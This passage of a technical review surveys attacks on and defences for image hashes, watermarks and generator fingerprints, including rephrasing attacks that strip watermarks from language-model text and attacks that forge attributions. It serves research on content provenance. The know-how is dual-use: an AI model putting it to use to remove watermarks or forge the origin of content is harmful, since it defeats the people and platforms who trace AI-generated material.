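They also proposed flipping some of the hash's bits at random, to mislead an attacker who learns from how the hash responds to each change. Flipping a tenth of the bits cut the best evasion rate from 92 to 27 per cent for PhotoDNA and from 28 to 2 per cent for NeuralHash. But the flips also affect honest copies. In PDQ, a tenth of the bits is about 26, which is most of the 31 differences that Meta's threshold allows in a match.

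### What a hash reveals about its picture

Sharing hashes can compromise privacy if someone can learn about a picture from its hash. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a picture's subject from its NeuralHash alone. It chose correctly among 1,000 categories 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. That reveals little about one picture, but thousands of hashes from the same phone could show what kinds of pictures its owner keeps.

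Reconstructing the picture is harder. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024), an earlier version of Madden and colleagues' study, warned that original images can be rebuilt from their hashes, but in the later version they conclude that hashes protect privacy well enough. Reconstruction failed on varied photographs. It partly worked only with PhotoDNA, on handwritten digits and portraits, where all the pictures look much alike, and even then the rebuilt faces were unrecognisable.

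### Training a hash that comes with a proof

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. One example is *DINOHash* (2025), an open-source hash for tracing AI-generated images. Its developers trained it on attacked images and described it as resistant to adversarial attack, but in a later test white-box attacks evaded it every time.

Certified robustness offers a stronger assurance, a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the outcome. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the first perceptual hash with such a guarantee, *CertPHash*. It is a neural network that learns to reproduce the hashes of an existing system such as PhotoDNA or PDQ. During training, the software calculates limits on how far any permitted change could move a picture's hash, and three penalties shape the network accordingly:

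- The anti-evasion penalty grows with the greatest distance that a change could put between a picture's hash and its correct value.
- The anti-collision penalty applies when a change could bring the hashes of two different pictures too close together.
- The functionality penalty keeps these calculated limits stable, so that the network still learns a useful hash.

After training, a verification program checks each picture. To rule out evasion, it calculates a range that must contain the hash of every permitted variant, and confirms that this range lies within the match threshold. To rule out collisions, it works backwards from the picture's hash to a region containing every picture whose hash could match it. If the regions for two pictures don't overlap, neither picture can be altered to match the other within the limits checked.

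Yang and colleagues certified their network against evasion on all their test photographs, for changes of up to 8 of 255 steps in each colour value. A second network, which they trained on attacked images without the calculated limits, was certified on only 0.01 per cent of the photographs. Real attacks that exceeded the certified size evaded the certified network 1 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the second network, and forced collisions 19 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent. On photographs, certified training therefore greatly reduced evasion but gave little extra protection against forgery.

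CertPHash still did well at ordinary matching. Yang and colleagues scored each hash on how well it separated edited copies of a picture from unrelated pictures, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. CertPHash averaged 0.98 over 16 kinds of edit, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash.

The main limitation is the small scale of the tests. The photographs were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the collision check needs so much computation that the researchers could run it only on a small network and handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. In that test, 95 per cent of images passed at PDQ's threshold of 90. Nobody has yet certified a hash of ordinary photographs against forged matches.

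### Adding protection to an existing hash

CertPHash requires a new network, but DualShield, which Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Double Down on Defense*, adds protection to existing hashes. Its first step, hardening, slightly alters a picture before it is published so that later copies will match it more reliably. Its second step, randomised smoothing, replaces the single comparison with a vote when somebody uploads a picture.

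For the vote, the system adds random noise to both the stored picture and the upload, compares their hashes, repeats this with fresh noise, and takes the majority result. The noise shifts each colour value by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which DualShield sets to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A carefully chosen edit can push a single comparison across the threshold, but it has little effect on the vote. The noise is much larger than the edit, so the edited and unedited pictures produce almost the same range of noisy copies.

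This yields a guarantee. Let p be a lower limit on the probability that two noisy copies match, and let d be the size of the attacker's edit, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the worst case, the edit lowers the probability of a match to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

A match keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which means that d must be smaller than

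R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius, meaning that no edit smaller than R can turn the match into a non-match, whatever method the attacker uses. If p is 0.977, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and R is about 0.2.

The probability can't be computed exactly, so the system estimates it from 5,000 noisy comparisons and uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. Even if all 5,000 match, that limit is only 0.9986, which makes R equal to 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes that Sun and colleagues tested averaged exactly this value, and NeuralHash averaged 0.2987. The noise level and the number of comparisons therefore cap the radius at about 0.3. A radius of 0.4 with the same noise would take about 220,000 comparisons, all of them matches.

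### How small a radius of 0.3 is

The test pictures were 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values in all. If an edit of size 0.3 is spread evenly, each value changes by

0.3 / √786,432 ≈ 0.00034,

or less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Image files normally store whole steps, so even the faintest possible change to every value would be more than eleven times too large for the guarantee. An edit that stayed within it could change only about 5,800 of the values, by one step each. Saving a picture again at lower quality can easily change far more than that. Ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation fall outside the guarantee altogether.

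To test DualShield, Sun and colleagues attacked 300 pairs of pictures per hash, at three limits on the size of the edit. Their white-box attacker knew everything about the hash and the defence except the random noise. The table gives the share of evasion attempts that succeeded, averaged across the eight hashes.

| Largest edit allowed | Change per colour value if spread evenly | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
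|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 steps of 255 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.09% |
| 90 | 26 steps | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 180 | 52 steps | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |

Averaged over the three limits, DualShield cut white-box evasion from 98.6 to 11.8 per cent. Black-box evasion fell from 20.6 to 1.3 per cent, though the attacker could make at most 1,500 queries, far fewer than in the earlier studies. The smallest edits in the table are more than 130 times the certified radius. For edits between the certified radius and that size, the evidence of robustness is that these particular attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed.

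Evasion rates also varied widely between hashes. At the highest limit, attacks still evaded NeuralHash 60 per cent of the time and SimDINO 98 per cent, although edits of that size badly damage the picture. DualShield reduced evasion to zero for a version of CertPHash trained to imitate PDQ. But in this test, that hash matched every pair of unrelated pictures, with or without DualShield, so the zero is not evidence that it resists attack. Sun and colleagues used one match threshold for all eight hashes, which may not have suited this one. Without it, average white-box evasion under DualShield would be 13.5 per cent.

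Hardening accounts for much of the hashes' resistance to attack, but it has drawbacks. It visibly changed the texture of some pictures, and their structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.70 for DINOHash. It also made some hashes worse at recognising pictures after ordinary edits. For SSCD, a copy-detection hash, the mildest cropping tested defeated 2 per cent of matches before hardening and 79 per cent after it, so someone trying to evade the hardened hash would hardly need a sophisticated attack.

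Hardening also has to happen before the attacker gets the picture. A platform could harden everything its users publish, but not the copies of known abuse images that are already in circulation. Only smoothing can protect those, and on its own it let 43.8 per cent of white-box attacks and 18 per cent of black-box attacks succeed. Smoothing also needs the stored picture, to add noise to it, whereas many platforms hold only a list of hashes. It takes 100 noisy comparisons to judge a single pair, plus the 5,000 for the certificate, which would require a lot of computation with millions of listed pictures. Sun and colleagues tested neural networks trained to imitate PDQ and PhotoDNA, not the original systems.

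Sun and colleagues designed DualShield to stop evasion, not targeted collisions. For collisions, they tested only whether it made unaltered, unrelated pictures match more often, and for most of the hashes it did not. They leave stronger collision attacks to future work, so it is still unknown whether DualShield makes a match harder or easier to forge.

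## Can a fingerprint tolerate editing and still resist forgery?

For any given fingerprint, loosening the match threshold to accept more heavily edited copies also lets in more unrelated items, and tightening it keeps out more of both. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding et al., 2025) describes the same conflict for watermarks, where a verifier that accepts more altered versions of a picture runs a greater risk of crediting a picture to the wrong source.

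A better design can still reduce one error without increasing the other, as Sun and colleagues did for most of the hashes they strengthened against evasion.

### Two error rates and one threshold

In a toy example, a hash has 16 bits, ordinary editing flips each bit with a probability of 10 per cent, and the hashes of two unrelated pictures match at each bit with an independent probability of 50 per cent. Each threshold for the number of matching bits then has two error rates, one for rejecting edited copies and one for accepting unrelated pictures.

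| Match threshold (bits) | Edited copies missed | Unrelated pictures matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 10.5% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 cuts missed copies from about one in five to one in sixty, but makes false matches 18 times as common. A longer hash would lower both rates, because the fraction of bits that differ varies less by chance when there are more bits.

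These rates apply to pictures chosen without regard to the hash. If an unrelated picture matches with probability p, the probability of finding at least one match in n pictures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a threshold of 3, that is 66 per cent after 100 pictures and almost 99 per cent after 400. A longer hash makes trying unrelated pictures impractical, but an attacker who can compute the hash can check whether each change to a picture brings it closer to the target. The forged NeuralHash matches were therefore far easier to produce than to find by chance.

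Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, trace the problem to the usual guarantee for a hash, which assumes that two inputs are fixed before the hash function is drawn at random, so they can't depend on it. A real attacker often sees the function before choosing the inputs. Their example is two authorities that compare hashes of suspects' faces. Existing tools for noisy biometric data ensure that two pictures of the same face match and that randomly chosen different faces don't, but they don't protect against a person who studies the system and alters her face slightly to pass as someone else.

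### Hashes that stay correct for chosen inputs

Boyle and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement. Let P(x, y) be a yes-or-no property of two inputs, such as whether they differ in at most t bits. A property-preserving hash h comes with a procedure, Eval, that works out the answer from the two hashes alone. The hash is adversarially robust if no efficient attacker who has the full description of h can find, except with negligible probability, inputs x and y for which

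Eval(h(x), h(y)) ≠ P(x, y).

This rules out evasion and forgery together, since a wrong "no" and a wrong "yes" both count as failures.

Such inputs must exist if the hash is much shorter than its input, because many inputs then share a hash. The guarantee therefore assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. Boyle and colleagues needed only a collision-resistant hash, an ordinary cryptographic hash for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Their construction picks many overlapping subsets of the input's bits and hashes each subset separately. The more places two inputs differ in, the more subsets they disagree on. An attacker would have to find collisions in the cryptographic hash to fool the comparison. But the construction gives no guarantee for pairs whose distance is close to the threshold.

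*Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2021) removed that gap but relied on a new and little-studied assumption. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) replaced that assumption with one based on a well-studied problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing* (Holmgren, Liu and colleagues) later showed that collision-resistant hashing is enough for exact distances too.

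Their most compact version uses ideas from error-correcting codes. Each fingerprint contains a short summary of the input, and subtracting two summaries gives the summary of the difference between the inputs. If the inputs differ in at most t places, a decoder can recover those places. The fingerprint also contains a special collision-resistant hash, which confirms that the decoder found the true difference. If the inputs differ in more than t places, the decoder's output will fail that check.

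Holmgren and colleagues proved that any hash able to decide whether two n-bit inputs differ in at most t places needs more than log₂ C(n, t) bits, even without an attacker. For a million-bit input and a tolerance of 1 per cent, that is about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for a PDQ hash.

### Why a small Hamming distance is not likeness

These hashes give a precise comparison of bits, but a platform needs to know whether two pictures look alike. Brightening a photograph by one step changes every pixel's value, and shifting it sideways by one pixel can change nearly as many, though neither edit is visible. Changing the amount on a photographed cheque alters very few bits but matters a great deal. Fleischhacker and Simkin warn that if someone rewrites symbols from a larger alphabet as bits, the Hamming distance between the results has "no meaningful interpretation".

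*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) is better suited to images because it measures the size of each change instead of counting changed bits. Its guarantee covers only one direction of error, and exact versions for this distance and for Euclidean distance remain open problems. Even an exact version would treat a slightly shifted photograph as very different from the original.

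Holmgren and colleagues suggest describing each object by a list of features, each present or absent, and comparing the lists. The proof would cover the comparison but not the software that extracts the features, so an attacker would target the extraction. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, tested how well neural networks that turn pictures into features withstand such attacks. One network, SSCD, had a score of 0.986 out of 1 for separating edited copies from different pictures. Its score fell to 0.057 after a white-box attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 of 255 steps, meaning it nearly always rated different pictures as more alike than copies. Networks that performed better on ordinary pictures tended to resist slightly more, but the attack broke all of them.

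### A limit for subtle watermarks

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a limit for watermarks that barely change an image. Their attacker adds random noise to an image and then has a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) clean it up. The evasion error e₀ is the share of watermarked images that the detector misses after this treatment, and the spoofing error e₁ is the share of unmarked images that it flags after the same treatment. For any detector,

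e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf(√a · W / (2√(2(1 − a)))).

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between watermarked and unmarked images, roughly the smallest average change needed to turn one collection into the other. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. The noise obscures the small difference between the two collections, and no later processing can recover it.

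If the expression inside erf equals 0.1, the two errors must add up to at least about 89 per cent, so a detector that flags only 1 per cent of unmarked images would miss at least about 88 per cent of watermarked ones. If the expression equals 2, the minimum falls to 0.5 per cent, which is hardly a constraint.

The spoofing error in this theorem is a false-positive rate on ordinary images, so the theorem doesn't measure how easily someone could frame a provider with a picture of their choice. Saberi and colleagues tested that separately. With only black-box access to the watermarking method, they got detectors to flag real photographs.

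A defender can escape the theorem by making W large. Tree-Ring, a watermark that changes generated images substantially, withstood the noise treatment. But Saberi and colleagues defeated it by training a substitute detector on collected images and using it to craft an attack that reduced the real detector's separation score to 0.14. According to *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026), making such a watermark more robust also shifts what the generator produces and lowers image quality.

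*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) sets another limit, which doesn't depend on how subtle the mark is. A cryptographic watermark written in an alphabet of q symbols can't survive independent changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of its symbols. For bits the limit is one half, because randomly flipping half the bits leaves no trace of the original. Attackers may be able to reach this limit with simple edits. An ordinary crop and resize caused errors in nearly half the signal of one Stable Diffusion watermark and erased it.

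### Watermarks in the sand

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, make a broader argument, which applies to text as well as images and holds even if the detector's key stays secret. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

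- The attacker can judge whether a candidate output answers the original prompt as well as the watermarked one does.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good output to any other.

An attacker who keeps making such changes, and rejects those that lower the quality, moves at random through the set of good outputs. Eventually the result no longer depends on the starting point, or therefore on the key. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent will then flag it only 1 per cent of the time. Flagging more outputs wouldn't solve this, because it would lead to more false accusations. Unlike Saberi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues don't assume that watermarked outputs resemble unmarked ones under each key.

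The attacker gets another output of equal quality, but its meaning may be different. That suits a student who needs any passable essay, but not someone who wants to repost a particular photograph. The argument therefore barely applies to fingerprints that identify copies of a specific picture, and Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can still help trace exact items.

In experiments, three text watermarks had average detection scores between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations before the attack. The attack lowered these to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the 1.645 needed for detection even at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. GPT-4, used as the judge, only slightly preferred the original texts to the attacked versions.

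In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) dispute both assumptions. They ran similar attacks on text and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, even after as many as 1,000 edits, so the edited texts still carried traces of the originals. The best automated judge of quality was only 77 per cent accurate when measured against human judgments. The attacks removed the watermark 26 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent when the results also had to pass a human quality check.

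The reply weakens the proof more than its conclusion. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to its source, and about a quarter of these texts did. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues expected better models to make both assumptions easier to satisfy. Simpler attacks can also do better. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing a text with a language model removed its watermark 70 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the scheme. But they measured the damage to the text with software, without human review.

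### What secrecy buys

If outsiders can't run the detector, they can't use it to guide a forgery. Holmgren and colleagues describe how to do this for hashes by encrypting each one with a secret key. With encryption, even a hash that is reliable only for inputs fixed in advance withstands attackers who can request hashes and comparisons but don't have the code. The overhead is small, but everyone else depends on the key holder to make comparisons.

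A key is less useful if the detector begins with a neural network that extracts features from the image, because an attacker who can give a new image the same features as a watermarked one doesn't need the key. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) separates the secrecy of the embedding and decoding steps from the robustness of this network.

Milis and colleagues measured how much access to a provider's detector helps attackers. They attacked four versions of text watermarks with three levels of access: no detector, a detector that returned only a yes or no, and one that returned a score for each token (a word or part of a word). The table gives the range of success rates across the four versions.

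| Attack | No detector | Yes or no only | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words | 2–34% | 2–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1–56% |

Public access mattered most for forgery, which was almost impossible without token scores. A yes-or-no service therefore seems to add little risk for text, at least from these attacks. Publishing an overall probability instead is about as risky as publishing the token scores, because an attacker can estimate a token's score from how the probability changes when that token is included.

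As a compromise, Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The provider publishes one key, so that anyone can run a basic check, and keeps the other secret. In an untouched text, the signals from the two keys should be about equally strong. An attacker guided by the public detector changes mainly the public signal, and the provider can test for the imbalance. The strongest forgery attack succeeded on almost all texts, but the provider's test caught most of the forgeries. Because outsiders can't run that test, anyone who gets a positive result from the public check still needs the provider to rule out a forgery.

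Fresh randomness can also limit what an attacker knows. In a randomised version that Holmgren and colleagues describe, the system makes new random choices each time it computes a hash. The attacker may know the method but must choose both inputs before seeing those choices. This version doesn't rely on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. But its guarantee no longer holds if the attacker sees the hash of one input before choosing the other, so a platform could not safely publish its list of hashes or store a readable copy on users' phones.

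### Signatures that tolerate editing

A digital signature lets anyone check a claim of origin without being able to forge one. The owner signs with a secret key, and others verify with a matching public key. But an ordinary signature covers an exact file, so it fails after any edit.

Early attempts to hide signatures in generated text had the same fragility. The scheme in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) is publicly checkable and unforgeable, but a signature takes up many tokens and a determined attacker can easily destroy it. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) combines signatures with error-correcting codes, but its scheme is still less robust than the codes themselves because the signature is so fragile.

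*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) addresses this by signing a property-preserving hash of the text instead of the text itself. The system generates text in blocks and hides in each block the previous block's hash and a signature on that hash. A verifier checks that the signature is valid and that the previous block is close enough to the one the owner signed. To pass off text that isn't close enough as genuine, an attacker would have to forge the signature or break the hash.

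Lin and colleagues make the two goals compatible by counting a text as forged only if it is far from every response the attacker has seen. An edited response can therefore still trigger the detector without counting as a forgery. They allow the attacker to collect watermarked responses and, in the public version, to hold the verification key. Earlier schemes that tolerated editing guaranteed only soundness, meaning that someone who knows nothing about the keys and has never seen watermarked text won't trigger the detector by accident.

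It is still unclear which edited texts the owner should answer for. Deleting "not" from a sentence may reverse its meaning while barely changing the text. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of similarity can settle such cases, so one version of their scheme also recovers the original passage so that a person can compare it with the edited one.

Public checking reduces robustness. The secret-key version tolerates substitutions in a fixed share of the text's bits, but the share that the public version tolerates shrinks as the security level rises. Neither guarantee covers insertions or deletions, which shift later text out of alignment with its blocks. Both versions also need text whose wording can vary enough to hold the signatures. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic watermark for text is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

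For images, Fairoze and colleagues proved that a robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable watermark can exist if its components do. The owner signs a list of the picture's features and hides the list and signature in the picture. A verifier extracts them, checks the signature, and compares the listed features with those of the picture being checked. That comparison again relies on a threshold and on the feature networks that failed under attack. The hidden data may also not fit, since common compact signatures alone take 384 to 512 bits and TrustMark, an existing image watermark, holds at most 200. Storing the data in an online database would avoid this limit, but then nobody could verify a picture while the database was down.

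MetaSeal tolerates more editing by turning the signature into a pattern like a QR code and hiding the pattern in the picture. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. Zhou and colleagues claim robustness to harmless edits such as compression only "to a certain extent". They accept this limit because they consider a false attribution worse than a missed one.

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) pairs a quick statistical check with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the owner embedded the mark, without revealing the secret used to embed it. A forged picture may pass the quick check but should fail the full one. Ko and Kim report that the system resisted forgery and removal attacks on two image generators and remained practical for outsiders to verify. *Reject and Report* (2026) instead ties each watermark to the content of its picture, so that a mark copied to another picture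 can be detected. Only someone who holds the secret key can run this check.

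## Can an image be traced to its generator without a watermark?

An image can often be traced to its generator without a watermark if it hasn't been altered and the generator is one of a known set of candidates. The best classifiers pick the right generator out of 25 or more at least 95 per cent of the time. But someone who wants to hide the source can usually do so without visibly changing the image, and can sometimes make it appear to come from a different generator.

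Attribution without a watermark relies on passive fingerprints, so it can also cover pictures from open-source and older generators that add no mark.

### Why generators leave traces

Many image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps until it becomes a full picture. A common way to double the length of a row is to insert a zero after every value and let a learned filter fill the gaps. If the original row has the frequency spectrum S(f), with f in cycles per pixel, the stretched row has the spectrum

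U(f) = S(2f).

The spectrum of any row of pixels repeats each time f rises by 1, so U repeats each time f rises by ½. The broad light and dark areas of the small grid therefore appear a second time, as the finest ripple that the larger grid can hold. For example, a plain grey row g, g, g becomes g, 0, g, 0, g, 0. The filter is supposed to smooth out this ripple, but if it doesn't do so fully, a faint, regular pattern remains across the picture.

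In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues found strong frequency patterns in images from every generative adversarial network (GAN) they examined. GANs were then the leading kind of image generator. Experiments with different ways of enlarging the generator's grid of values suggested that this step causes the patterns. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, Durall and colleagues found that both common ways of enlarging the grid can distort the frequency spectrum. They also proposed a training penalty that pushes a generator's spectrum closer to that of real photographs, so this trace may become fainter in future generators.

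Diffusion models leave similar patterns when they decode a compressed version of a picture into pixels. Their pictures also contain unusual amounts of fine and medium detail compared with photographs. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, found differences in coarser detail too. They partly turned real photographs into noise and had a diffusion model rebuild them, which gave pairs of pictures with the same content. A detector still scored the rebuilt pictures closer to "fake", mainly because of differences in coarse and medium detail. The rebuilt pictures also varied less from one another than real photographs do.

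*ManiFPT* (Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2024) gives a more general definition. Real photographs make up only a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and a generator never reproduces that part exactly. The paper calls a generated picture's deviation from that part an artefact, and defines the generator's fingerprint as the set of all its artefacts. In practice, the analyst has to estimate what real photographs look like from a sample of them.

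Some of these traces show only that a picture is synthetic. The best unmodified detector that Cozzolino and colleagues tested was trained on synthetic pictures from only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also detected pictures from nine other generators, so it must have relied on traces that the generators share. Attribution needs traces that differ between generators, and these depend on training as well as design. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* describes experiments in which the same GAN design left different fingerprints after training on different datasets.

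### From a trace to a name

To name a source, a classifier first needs pictures from each candidate generator to learn from. The method in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* cuts every picture into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. For each patch pᵢ, a small neural network gives every candidate generator k a score fₖ(pᵢ), and the verdict is the generator with the highest total,

ŷ = argmaxₖ Σᵢ wᵢ fₖ(pᵢ),

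where the weights wᵢ correct for patches that overlap.

Combining weak clues from many patches of a picture makes attribution much more accurate. In a test with 20 generators and little training data, the network identified the correct generator for 87 per cent of single patches and 98.6 per cent of whole pictures. A version that processed each picture as one large patch was correct only 52 per cent of the time. With more training data, the method reached 98.9 per cent accuracy on 25 generators, about ten of which share the same decoding component, and 95.0 per cent on 27 open and commercial generators.

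The network relies on fine texture. Its accuracy held up when the researchers filtered out the coarse shapes that carry most of a picture's content, but collapsed when they filtered out the fine detail. Most of the signal is also local, so it doesn't depend on the picture's overall layout. The researchers tested ordinary compression, blurring, resizing and cropping, but not deliberate attacks.

### How the traces hold up under attack

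Yao and Juarez were the first to test such attacks systematically, using 14 fingerprinting methods and 12 generators. The generators were six GANs, three diffusion models, and three variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild pictures. All of them produced 256-by-256-pixel faces. For each method, the researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 pictures per generator. They then attacked up to 100 correctly attributed pictures from each generator, keeping the changes too small for people to notice.

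The stronger of the two black-box attackers trained a substitute classifier on images from the same 12 generators, while the weaker one made only ordinary image edits. The table gives results for seven of the methods, and its black-box results are for the stronger attacker.

| What the method measures | Accuracy on untouched pictures | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | White-box forgery | Black-box forgery |
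|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5% | 100% | 78.2% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Average strength of wave patterns | 94.9% | 100% | 92.7% | 98.9% | 14.0% |
| Which colour values occur side by side | 91.0% | 97.5% | 84.8% | 51.6% | 11.3% |
| Deviation from real photographs, in frequencies | 84.2% | 31.1% | 70.6% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| How quickly fine detail fades | 79.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
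| Noise left after denoising | 66.7% | 100% | 9.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| Deviation from real photographs, in colour values | 63.8% | 91.4% | 2.3% | 16.4% | 0.0% |

White-box evasion succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against 11 of the 14 methods, and evasion using the substitute classifier succeeded more than half the time against nine. For six methods, a single mild edit such as slight resizing eliminated more than half of the correct attributions.

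The neural network was the most accurate method on untouched pictures, but the white-box attacker evaded both it and the method based on leftover noise every time. Against the substitute classifier, the noise method lost only about a tenth of its correct attributions, while the neural network lost more than three-quarters. After that attack, the noise method would still identify the right generator for about 60 per cent of all pictures, compared with about 21 per cent for the neural network. Yao and Juarez suggest that the structured noise is hard to erase for someone who can't see how the method measures it. But this resistance is of limited use to an investigator, because the method identifies the wrong generator for one untouched picture in three.

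White-box attacks on deviations in frequencies succeeded only 31.1 per cent of the time because they had to work from a poor approximation of the method. An attacker with full access could still use the substitute classifier, which succeeded 70.6 per cent of the time, so the low white-box figure doesn't mean that the method is safer when attackers know more.

The black-box figures may be somewhat high. Yao and Juarez tried several settings for each picture and counted a success if any worked, but an attacker who can't run the real system would not know which altered picture to use. On the other hand, they used the same general attacks on every method, and attacks designed for a particular method would probably do better.

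### Why forgery is harder than evasion

With only two candidate generators, evasion and forgery are the same thing, because a picture that is no longer attributed to one must be attributed to the other. With 12, an evader succeeds if the picture is attributed to any of the 11 wrong generators, while a forger needs it to be attributed to a particular one, which may require changing the picture much more.

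The researchers chose each forgery's target at random from the 11 wrong generators, so an attack meant only to evade attribution would hit the target by luck once in every 11 successes. For the neural network, luck alone would give a forgery rate of about 7 per cent, slightly more than the 5.7 per cent the black-box forger achieved. Only two methods had black-box forgery rates above 15 per cent, and the highest was 25.5 per cent. With white-box access, forgery succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time against four methods, including the two most accurate. These rates are averages and don't show the differences between targets, and a real forger might pick a company whose generator is easy to imitate.

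Fingerprinting methods that were weak against evasion tended to be weak against forgery too. Among generators, however, a trace that was harder to remove was usually easier to imitate. Yao and Juarez explain this by saying that a classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each generator. An attacker can easily move an image out of a small, isolated region but has difficulty moving one in, and the opposite is true of a large region. On average, the traces of diffusion models and variational autoencoders were harder to remove and easier to imitate than those of GANs. The pattern varied a lot between fingerprinting methods, though, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

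Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Untraceable DeepFakes via Traceable Fingerprint Elimination* that evasion nearly always succeeded against six attribution systems that the attacker knew nothing about, and still succeeded in most cases after defenders had strengthened the systems.

### Beyond small pictures of faces

Yao and Juarez tested only small pictures of faces from generators now several years old, and the true source was always one of 12 known candidates. Their success rates may not apply to current generators. For example, larger pictures have more patches to examine, but a longer list of candidates makes attribution harder to begin with.

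Attribution can fail on newer generators even without an attacker. In *ImageAttributionBench*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on 31 recent generators, 14 of them commercial, using pictures of people, animals, buildings, rooms and everyday objects. Average accuracy was 90.4 per cent on clean pictures but fell to 47.3 per cent after ordinary compression, shrinking or blurring.

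Accuracy fell just as far when the subject matter changed. The researchers trained each method on one kind of picture, such as cat faces, and tested it on the nine other kinds. Average accuracy was 45.6 per cent, and 24.2 per cent when the pictures were also degraded. A classifier trained on cats did better on dogs than on less similar subjects, so it had partly learned how each generator renders cats. High accuracy in tests on one subject, such as faces, may therefore come partly from the subject rather than from a trace common to all of a generator's pictures.

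Methods that focus on small patches tended to do better on new subjects. PatchForensics, for example, was still right 70 per cent of the time. But moderate JPEG compression cut its accuracy on familiar subjects from 94 to 15 per cent, because compression destroys fine texture. Omni-DFA averaged 90 per cent on degraded pictures but only 40 per cent on new subjects. None of the 13 methods did well on both.

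### Keeping the test secret

The attacks on fingerprints work best when the attacker can run or imitate the detector. Yao and Juarez designed SPRINT to prevent this. For each generator j, the verifier uses a secret key to choose a set Sⱼ of 32 colour values out of the 196,608 in a 256 by 256 picture. A neural network then learns to predict those 32 values from the picture as a whole, using only pictures from that generator. It picks up how neighbouring pixels relate to each other in that generator's output, so its predictions are worse for pictures from anywhere else. The error for a new picture x is

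eⱼ(x) = (1/32) Σᵢ (rⱼᵢ(x) − xᵢ)², for i in Sⱼ,

where xᵢ is the actual colour value and rⱼᵢ(x) is the prediction. SPRINT names the generator whose network has the smallest error. Without the key, an attacker can build a similar detector, but it will almost certainly learn to predict the wrong values.

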